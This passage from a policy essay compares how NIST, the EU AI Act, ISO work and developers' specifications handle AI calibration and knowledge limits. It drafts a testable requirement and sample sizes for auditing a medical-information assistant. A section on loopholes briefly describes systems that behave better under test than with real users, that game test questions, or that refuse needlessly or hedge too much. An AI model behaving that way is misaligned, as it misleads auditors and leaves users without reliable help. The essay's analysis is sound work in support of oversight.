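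The Future of Life Institute (2020), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, argued that a single probability should not be enough to satisfy the principle, because one number mixes different kinds of uncertainty. A program that identifies birds might give a probability of 50% because a picture falls between two species that are well represented in its training data, or because the picture is unlike anything in that data. In the first case the user can compare the two species, but in the second the figure means very little.

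The two proposals are compatible, because Hyatt's rewrite would still have limited the system to the conditions it was designed for. A tool could first check whether a question is within its subject and, if it is, give calibrated probabilities. That would be more useful than a rule that only lets a system answer or decline, provided that someone tests both steps.

Another principle in the same document, "Explanation Accuracy", became looser between the draft and the final text. The draft required an explanation to reflect the system's process for generating the output. The final version requires it to reflect the reason for the output "and/or" the system's process. Suppose a bank rejects a loan application and truthfully explains that its model compares each applicant with past borrowers on 40 factors. The explanation seems to satisfy the final wording because it describes the process, but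 the applicant still doesn't know which factor led to the rejection.

The Knowledge Limits principle leaves out most of what a requirement needs. Its subject is "a system", so it gives no company or person a duty. It covers only systems that are intended or required to be explainable, and Phillips and colleagues state that their principles do not cover how people use a system once it is deployed. It makes confidence the measure but includes no method for obtaining it, no threshold, and no requirement for proof. These gaps are understandable because Phillips and colleagues present the principles as a starting point for later work on measurement, but a law or contract that copied the principle's wording would have the same gaps.

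People also explain their decisions badly, and the Future of Life Institute worried that readers would treat human performance as an acceptable standard rather than a point of comparison. The same concern applies to confidence, because a rule that allowed a system to be as overconfident as an average person would be easy to meet and would protect users poorly.

### What NIST's later framework keeps

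NIST returned to knowledge limits in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists outcomes that an organisation should aim for. Three of them are closely related to the earlier principle:

- Map 2.2 asks the organisation to document the system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output.
- Measure 2.5 asks it to show that the system is valid and reliable, and to document how far its results apply beyond the conditions in which developers built it.
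- Measure 2.6 asks it to show that the system is safe and can "fail safely", particularly if someone makes it operate beyond its knowledge limits.

These outcomes fill one of the principle's gaps by assigning the work to an organisation. But they put the knowledge in the system's documentation rather than in the system. A supplier of a legal research tool could meet Map 2.2 by writing in the manual that the tool sometimes cites cases that do not exist. A lawyer reading an answer that contained an invented case would get no warning from the tool itself.

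Measure 2.6 comes closer to abstention, though the system does not have to decline to answer. When people operate it beyond its limits, it should fail safely, without dangerous results. For the legal tool, failing safely might mean that it stops citing cases when it cannot reach its database, instead of producing citations from memory.

The framework's threshold is the organisation's own "risk tolerance". A supplier that decides to tolerate invented cases in 5% of answers therefore meets the threshold if its tool produces them in 4%. The framework calls for assessments to involve people who did not build the system, but these can be employees of the same company. None of the three outcomes mentions confidence or calibration. The framework recommends "measures of uncertainty" for test results, but a margin of error on a tool's overall accuracy does not help a user judge a particular answer.

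NIST is revising the framework. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those instructions include nothing about knowledge limits. NIST is also drafting templates for the documents that suppliers publish about their systems (Amironesei and Dunietz, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, 2026).

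### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is more demanding because it is a law, and companies that break it can be fined. Its main duties on accuracy and oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes such as selecting job applicants or judging whether someone is creditworthy.

A tool intended to help a judge research and interpret the law is on the list of high-risk systems, but a tool that helps a lawyer prepare a brief is not. ChatGPT, as Schwartz used it, would therefore fall outside these duties. Three articles matter most for high-risk systems.

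**Article 13** requires the supplier to give instructions to the organisation that will use the system. The instructions must include the system's expected accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

**Article 14** requires the supplier to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, and can disregard or override its output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

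Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Suppliers of systems that keep learning after release must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

An auditor can check a declared accuracy figure. If a supplier declares that its hiring tool is right 85% of the time and a test under the same conditions finds 70%, the auditor has grounds to challenge the figure. But systems with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much they help users tell right answers from wrong ones, as the four systems in the earlier calibration example did.

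Article 14 relies on overseers, rather than the system, to recognise the system's limits. That is reasonable when overseers have the time and knowledge, but experiments on reliance suggest that information about uncertainty often fails to make people more selective about when to rely on a system. A supplier could display uncertainty in good faith and reasonably claim to have made overseers aware of the risk, even if their decisions had not improved.

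Article 15's provision on continued learning is narrower than a duty to update on evidence. It would apply to a legal research tool that learned from lawyers' filings, including some that cited cases the tool had invented, and then treated those cases as better established. It wouldn't apply to a tool whose weights never change after release, even if it kept citing a repealed statute. The general duties on accuracy might cover that failure, but they don't specify how quickly a system must reflect a change in the law.

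Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision that relied on certain high-risk systems harms them and has legal or similarly significant effects. If they ask, the organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is close to a right to the real reasons, but the article sets no test for whether the explanation matches what happened inside the system.

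The EU AI Act specifies who has the duty, and for which uses, much more clearly than NIST's texts do. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, measured by a metric that the supplier largely chooses. Article 15 sets no numerical threshold, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. To show compliance, the supplier must keep technical documentation that regulators can inspect. Suppliers of most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses assess their own compliance before selling them, so an outside auditor may never see the system.

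The duties in Articles 13 to 15 do not yet apply. National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Other laws, such as those on medical devices, may still apply in the meantime.

Separate duties apply to developers of general-purpose models, such as the models behind chatbots. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers meet these duties. For the most capable models, the code lists a tendency to "hallucinate" among the characteristics to consider when looking for serious risks, but it sets no acceptable rate.

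### Standards for measuring uncertainty

Technical standards could supply the numbers and methods that the Act leaves out. A supplier that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the Commission requested and formally listed, is presumed to have met the corresponding part of the law. Engineers in standards committees may therefore influence what "appropriate" accuracy means in practice as much as regulators do.

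ISO/IEC has a project to write a technical specification, TS 25223, titled *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* (2024). On 6 August 2024 it was at stage 20.00, which means a committee had accepted the project into its programme but had not yet agreed a text. ISO uses technical specifications when a subject is still developing or lacks enough agreement for a full standard.

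*Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, a project proposal from the British standards body BSI, lists nine related standards and projects and states that none of them considers uncertainty quantification in detail. The nine cover matters such as risk management, transparency, and the robustness of neural networks.

The proposal's reason for measuring uncertainty is similar to Tsuei's. Training data often cannot represent everything a system will meet in use, and good estimates of uncertainty can help people monitor the system while it runs. The planned document would define terms, describe methods and their applications, and set out guidance and requirements in its seventh clause. The proposal justifies the requirements by the need for "objectively verifiable criteria", which the NIST and EU texts mostly lack.

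It is too early to know whether those criteria will include a limit on calibration error or a test of discrimination. The notice does not mention calibration. It is also unclear how much the document will help with chatbots. DIN's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* (2024), the German standards body's record of the project, assigns it to a joint working group on functional safety, the field that deals with preventing equipment from causing harm when something fails. A method suited to a factory sensor whose possible outputs engineers can list may not work for a chatbot that answers open questions.

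Even a finished specification would not by itself give a system the AI Act's presumption of conformity, which comes from following harmonised European standards. A regulator or hospital could still use it to require a tested measure of uncertainty without having to invent one.

### Developers' specifications and system cards

The behaviour specifications of OpenAI and Anthropic ask for calibration more directly than any of these public texts. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model's expressed confidence should match the likelihood that its conclusions are correct. The model should generally mention uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. It should take particular care when the stakes are high, and avoid uninformative hedging.

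In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and to be transparent about its own confidence and reasoning. An auditor can test calibration by grading Claude's answers. The transparency requirement assumes that Claude has its own confidence to report. OpenAI's sentence avoids this assumption because it compares the confidence a model expresses with how often the model is right.

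The constitution goes further in asking that the reasoning Claude writes before an answer reflect what really drives its behaviour. Experiments with planted hints can only partly test this.

The Model Spec also makes auditing harder because, by default, the model should express uncertainty in ordinary language and not as percentages unless a user or developer asks for figures. That may be sensible for readers, but an auditor can't calculate a calibration error from "I think" and "probably" without first deciding what numbers they stand for. The auditor could ask for percentages, but would then be testing something that most users never see. Another option is the test Kalai and colleagues propose, with stated confidence thresholds.

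Both companies also want their models to avoid sycophancy, but neither document sets a maximum rate for any of these failures. The documents are therefore closer to statements of intent than to requirements, though outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with what its developer promised.

Developers publish some relevant measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, gives accuracy and hallucination rates on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The main reasoning model got 55% right and 40% wrong, which implies that it declined to answer about 5%. A smaller version got 22% right and 26% wrong, so it declined about half. Because OpenAI publishes both rates, readers can apply whatever penalty for errors suits their use. If each right answer earns 1 point and each error loses 1, the larger model scores 15 per 100 questions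 and the smaller one −4. If each error loses 3 points, the smaller model ranks higher, with −56 against −65.

These rates do not show whether the models expressed more doubt about the 40% or 26% of answers that were wrong. They also come from a single test of short questions with known answers, which OpenAI chose and ran. A system card would be more useful to someone deciding when to rely on a model if it also gave the shares of right answers and of wrong answers that carried a warning, both overall and in the subjects for which people most often use the model.

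### Which parts each text leaves blank

The table compares the texts on the five parts of a requirement. "Blank" means the text does not specify that part or uses a word, such as "sufficient", that an auditor could not apply without further guidance.

| Text | Properties named | Who | Which uses | What measure | What threshold | What proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Limits principle (2021) | Knowing limits; abstention | Blank | Systems meant to be explainable | Confidence, with no method | Blank | Blank |
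| AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Knowing limits, as documentation | Organisations that adopt it | Those the organisation chooses | The organisation's choice | The organisation's own risk tolerance | Documents and tests, often internal |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Accuracy; limits, as information for people | Mainly the supplier | High-risk systems | Accuracy, by a declared metric | Blank, apart from the supplier's declared figure | Technical documentation, often self-assessed |
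| ISO/IEC TS 25223 (in preparation) | Uncertainty estimates | Not settled | AI systems in general | Planned | Not settled | Not settled |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) | Calibration; knowing limits; resisting sycophancy | OpenAI | Its own models | Expressed confidence against correctness | Blank | Blank |
| Anthropic's constitution (2026) | Calibration; faithful reasoning; resisting sycophancy | Anthropic | Its Claude models | Blank | Blank | Blank |

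## Writing a requirement that can be tested

Most official texts leave the threshold and the proof to the system's supplier. Researchers have proposed stronger duties, but the three main proposals don't give an auditor a number to test against either. A requirement can include such numbers, at least for a product that covers a limited subject. Checking it takes thousands of graded answers, and the results go out of date when the product or its users change.

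### What three proposals would have an auditor check

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes judging AI systems by whether their statements are true, regardless of what the systems believe. One reason is that nobody can reliably establish what an AI system believes. Another is that a rule that only forbids systems from saying what they don't believe would reward them for believing convenient falsehoods. If a drug company trained its chatbot to believe that the company's painkiller had no side effects, the chatbot could tell patients this without breaking the rule.

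No system can avoid every falsehood, so Evans and colleagues would prohibit only "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as such. An auditor would first judge how likely the statement is to be false, using all the information now available, and then compare it with what similar systems say in the same situation. If a chatbot says that a drug is safe in pregnancy, and nearly all comparable chatbots say that it is unsafe or that they don't know, the statement was negligent. The comparison is with other systems because a standard based on the chatbot's own abilities would reward companies for supplying weak ones. But if every chatbot on the market makes the same mistake, the auditor will find no negligence this way. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could then build their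 own system for comparison, though this would be expensive.

They propose one kind of body to certify systems before release and another to rule on complaints afterwards. They also explain why calibration is not enough. A system that gave 90% confidence to nine clearly true statements and one clearly false one would be perfectly calibrated, but the false statement might have the most serious consequences.

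*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) proposes a legal duty on companies that provide language models to minimise "careless speech". An answer is careless speech if an average user would reasonably take it as fact and it has at least one of seven defects, including invented facts, one-sided sources, missing context, no sign of uncertainty, and references that do not support the text.

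They find few duties to tell the truth in EU law, and those mostly apply to public bodies and particular professions. The most promising precedent they find is a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that Google's autocomplete infringed a businessman's rights by suggesting "fraud" and "Scientology" after his name. Google did not have to check its suggestions in advance, but once it knew of an infringement, it had to act and prevent similar ones.

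The duty that Wachter and colleagues propose would apply before anyone complained. Companies would have to draw on diverse sources, report publicly on how they align their models with the truth, and involve the public on contentious topics. No single body would decide what is true. An auditor could check the reports and consultations, but a company could complete both and still supply a chatbot that confidently gives wrong doses. Instances of careless speech would also be hard to count because, as Wachter and colleagues accept, people can reasonably disagree about what qualifies. In announcing the paper, the University of Oxford (2024) mentions building fact checking and confidence scoring into outputs, which would be easier to test.

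Marchal and colleagues ask for competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous" behaviour. For competence, experts would test a system against an agreed threshold in each subject before wide release. They would also test whether its knowledge stays current. For example, a system updated with the name of a new pope should also update its answers about the Catholic Church's views.

For falsifiability, the system would, on request, give the evidence for a conclusion, explain how it weighed conflicting evidence, and state the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. An auditor can test those conditions. If an assistant says that its advice would change if the patient were pregnant, the auditor can ask again about a pregnant patient and check whether the advice changes. Virtuous behaviour, which includes truthfulness, humility and a willingness to revise beliefs, is the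 vaguest of the three, but tests of abstention and of responses to new evidence cover much of it.

### A requirement for a medical-information assistant

The example requirement below applies to an assistant that answers the public's questions about health. No regulator has proposed it, and a regulator would have to defend its own choice of numbers.

The company that offers the assistant to the public must meet the requirement, even if another company built the underlying model. An insurer or hospital that changes the assistant's instructions must meet it for its own version. Evans and colleagues similarly divide responsibility between a system's developer and whoever instructs it.

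The requirement covers factual questions about symptoms, medicines and treatments, in every language in which the company offers the assistant. The assistant must show a confidence of 80%, 90% or 95% with each answer. If its confidence is below 75%, it must decline to answer and tell the user who can help.

The table gives the measure, threshold and proof for each property.

| Property | Measure | Threshold | Proof |
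|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Share of right answers at each confidence level, in each medical field | Within 5 percentage points of the stated level, including the margin of error | About 3,000 graded answers per field |
| Discrimination | AUROC across all questions, counting a refusal as the lowest level of confidence | At least 0.75 | The same answers, plus answers to the questions it declined, which the auditor requires it to give |
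| Abstention | Share of its answers that could cause serious harm; share of declined questions it would have got right | Below 1%; below 75% | At least 300 answers with no dangerous error; the same required answers |
| Updating | Share of right answers it replaces with wrong ones after a bare objection; share of wrong answers it corrects when shown current official guidance; delay in reflecting new guidance | At most 5%; at least 90%; at most 14 days | Scripted conversations, and questions whose answers have recently changed |

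For all four properties, an outside auditor tests the assistant in the form the public uses, on questions the company has not seen. Two clinicians grade each answer. The auditor repeats the test for each new version. The company keeps records of the versions and logs of the documents the assistant retrieves.

A system can meet the first three thresholds together. Suppose an assistant gets 1,000 questions. It declines 200, half of which it would have got right, and answers 200 at 80% confidence, 300 at 90% and 300 at 95%, with perfect calibration. Its AUROC is 0.77. It would still need to keep its dangerous errors below 1%, which calibration does not ensure. Even at 95% confidence, one answer in 20 is wrong, and a tenfold overdose affects calibration no more than a wrong approval date does.

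The first updating threshold covers only switches from a right answer to a wrong one, so when a user objects, the assistant may still lower its confidence or refer them to a pharmacist.

### How many answers the proof needs

If an auditor grades *n* randomly chosen answers and a share *p* are right, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 90 are right, the margin of error on its accuracy is about 6 percentage points either way. With 900 answers and the same accuracy, the margin is about 2 points.

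Whether an assistant can meet the draft requirement depends on the number of answers tested. At the 90% level, the whole range of plausible values for its true share of right answers must lie between 85% and 95%. No result from 100 answers can meet this condition. With 900 answers, any result from 785 to 840 right answers meets it, and an assistant that is truly right 90% of the time would pass more than 99% of tests.

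The same precision takes about 1,600 answers at the 80% level and 475 at the 95% level, which brings the total for all three levels to nearly 3,000 per field. Fifty medical fields would require 45,000 answers at the 90% level alone, and almost 150,000 at all three. If two clinicians each spent two minutes on every answer, grading them all would take about 10,000 hours of clinician time. The auditor would also need to ask more questions than that, because the system would refuse some and answer others at a confidence level that already had enough answers.

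A regulator could reduce the cost by combining similar fields, or by demanding this precision only where mistakes are dangerous. Checking only low-confidence answers would be a poor way to save money. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that this can miss errors among confident answers, and samples answers from different confidence levels instead. Another AI model could do most of the grading, but people would still have to grade some answers to estimate how often the model was wrong. Uncertainty about that error rate would widen the final margin of error.

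If an assistant makes dangerous errors in 1% of its answers, its chance of giving 300 answers without one is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An auditor who sees 300 answers without a dangerous error can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. If one answer contains a dangerous error, the auditor needs about 470 answers in total, with no second error, to be equally confident.

To pass such a test reliably, an assistant needs an error rate well below 1%. One with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of giving 300 error-free answers in a row. Testing many fields requires more answers in each, because a bad assistant has more chances to pass one by luck. To be 95% confident about all 50 fields together, the auditor would need about 690 error-free answers per field. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) similarly adjusts for 50 comparisons. With that adjustment,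 even zero disagreements in 1,250 cases could not certify a risk below about 0.5%, compared with about 0.2% for a single comparison.

A small audit can fail to show that a good system is reliable or to detect the faults in a bad one. In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini got one of 96 new mathematics problems wrong, but a certificate based on another 96 problems could only guarantee an error rate below 21.9%. The certification method is especially cautious. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) simulated calibration errors that confidence scores alone would not reveal. A test designed to find these errors detected them 13% of the time with a sample size of 100, 44% with 500 and 98% with 2,000.

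*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, argues that calibration is harder to verify than accuracy. It estimates that the 14,042 questions of the MMLU exam can establish a model's accuracy to within about 0.6 percentage points, but its calibration error only to within about 2.8. It also argues that calibration becomes harder to verify as models improve, because when mistakes are rare, an auditor needs more answers to tell whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

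In an illustration for the EU AI Act, Wang calculates that certifying calibration to within 2 points for ten groups of people, the smallest being 5% of the population, would take 1.25 million graded answers. This seems far too high. By his formula, testing the smallest group takes 125,000 answers drawn at random from the whole population, but the same answers could be used to test all ten groups. An auditor who sampled each group separately would need 6,250 answers per group, or 62,500 in total.

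His estimates also assume that a model can state any confidence from 0 to 100%, so the auditor has to estimate a whole curve. If the assistant is limited to three levels, as in the draft, the auditor only has to estimate three proportions. Users get slightly less detail, but the requirement becomes much easier to check.

### How a system can pass and still fail

A company worried about blame might make its assistant hedge everything. An assistant that showed 80% confidence on answers that were right 95% of the time would fail the calibration threshold. Needless refusals are harder to detect. Suppose the assistant in the earlier example also declined 100 easy questions, of which it would have got 98 right. Across all the questions it declined, it would have got 66% right, which is still below the 75% limit. But its AUROC would fall from 0.77 to 0.70, so it would fail the discrimination threshold.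 The thresholds work better together, but none of them covers wording, so an assistant could show 95% confidence and then surround the answer with ten lines of warnings. Evans and colleagues expect users to prefer systems that avoid excessive caveats, but this helps only if users have a choice.

A company that knew the test questions could also train its assistant on the answers. Asking a question usually sends it to the company's servers, so the auditor can safely use each one only once. Replacing thousands of questions per field for every version of the assistant would be expensive. Even if the questions were new, the company could train on others in the same style. This could raise the score on tidy exam questions without helping a worried parent who leaves out half the relevant facts.

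A system may also behave differently when tested. Volkswagen deliberately programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and reduce pollution only during those tests. An AI system could do something similar without anyone intending it, if it had learned to be more careful with questions that looked like an exam. Evans and colleagues warn that a system could be truthful with automated testers but lie to real people.

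The auditor can use ordinary accounts and imitate the way real users write. They could also examine real conversations if users consent, perhaps the first few hundred after release, as Evans and colleagues suggest. But people who agree to share conversations about their health may not be typical, and clinicians often can't tell from a conversation what was wrong with the patient.

A dishonest company could also give the auditor one model and the public a cheaper one. Evans and colleagues knew of no general way for users to verify software running on someone else's computers without trusting some part of the system. A trusted third party could host the certified model. Alternatively, inspectors could make occasional checks and revoke certification if they found cheating, but this would deter a company only if it had a realistic chance of being caught.

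The assistant's users or their questions may change even if the assistant does not. Suppose 90% of its test questions concern adults and 10% concern children. Of the answers it gives at 90% confidence, 92% are right for adults and 72% for children, or 90% overall. If a parenting website then adopts the assistant and half of the questions concern children, only 82% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence will be right. Testing adults and children separately would reveal the weakness in advance, and the company could monitor the mix of questions after release. This does not help with questions that belong to no tested group, such as those about a new disease.

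Finally, the company may update the assistant after certification. The certificate should therefore apply to one version, and the company should have to report changes. Marchal and colleagues suggest public logs of significant model updates. But companies will disagree with regulators about which updates are significant, and the documents an assistant retrieves may change daily. A quick test of 100 answers after each small update would detect a large fall, but it could miss one of 5 points because its margin is 6 points.

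Certificates should also expire. Wang proposes calculating how long they last by dividing the permitted error by the rate at which calibration drifts. If an assistant is allowed an error of 5 points and drifts by 1 point a month, its certificate lasts five months. Nobody knows the rate of drift beforehand, so a regulator would have to set the first expiry date cautiously and adjust it as results came in.

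### Three objections

The exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as a speed limit is, and a regulator could just as well have chosen 74% or 78% instead of 75%. But the choice depends on how harmful mistakes are, which patients and doctors can discuss without knowing any statistics. As with penalties on a test, 75% suits someone who thinks a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, and about 91% suits someone who thinks it does ten times as much. Marchal and colleagues want the public to help set such thresholds, and Evans and colleagues would raise standards as the technology improves.

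If the draft leaves the number out, the company chooses it instead. The objection is stronger against a single number for everyone, since a refusal does more harm to people who can't easily see a doctor. A regulator could let users request a best guess with a clear warning, but the draft would then need separate thresholds for those answers.

Answers that have no agreed truth are also hard to grade. Two good clinicians may disagree about how to treat a person's back pain, and an assistant's reply may run to several paragraphs. Evans and colleagues offer the best approach, which is to judge whether a statement's confidence suits the evidence. On an unsettled question, a confident claim for either side could be negligent. Even an unpopular claim would be acceptable if the system expressed it cautiously and mentioned that most experts disagree.

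Graders can also divide a long answer into separate claims and score the ones clinicians agree on. But a company could then lower its error rate by adding obvious truths to every answer, a danger that Evans and colleagues recognise. To prevent this, the auditor can count an answer as wrong if any important claim in it is wrong.

If the clinicians agree on how to grade only 85% of the answers, the calibration results apply only to those answers, and the certificate should include that limit. Grading also gives whoever does it some power over what AI systems may say. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture a grading body, and Wachter and colleagues reject a single arbiter of truth for any purpose. These concerns are a good reason to begin with subjects such as drug doses and leave out contested political questions.

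The third objection is that duties should fall on organisations rather than on the properties of models. The "fault lines" paper proposes regulating the points where a system's outputs enter human judgement, and the duty Wachter and colleagues propose mostly concerns a company's procedures. A regulator can inspect a company, fine it and order it to change, while a model's behaviour may vary with its version, settings and instructions.

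The draft already places its duty on a company, which has to prove that its product is calibrated and has the other properties. Without tests of these properties, a company could follow every procedure while its assistant kept giving wrong doses. Tests alone would also be inadequate, because they do not ensure that anyone reads complaints, keeps logs or withdraws a faulty version. Food law requires both. A dairy has to follow hygiene procedures and keep the bacteria in its milk below a limit.

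The size of the test can depend on the product. For example, a clinic whose assistant answers questions only from the clinic's own leaflets may be unable to afford 3,000 graded answers. A regulator could reasonably accept a smaller test, provided the assistant declines every question the leaflets do not cover and staff regularly check its answers.
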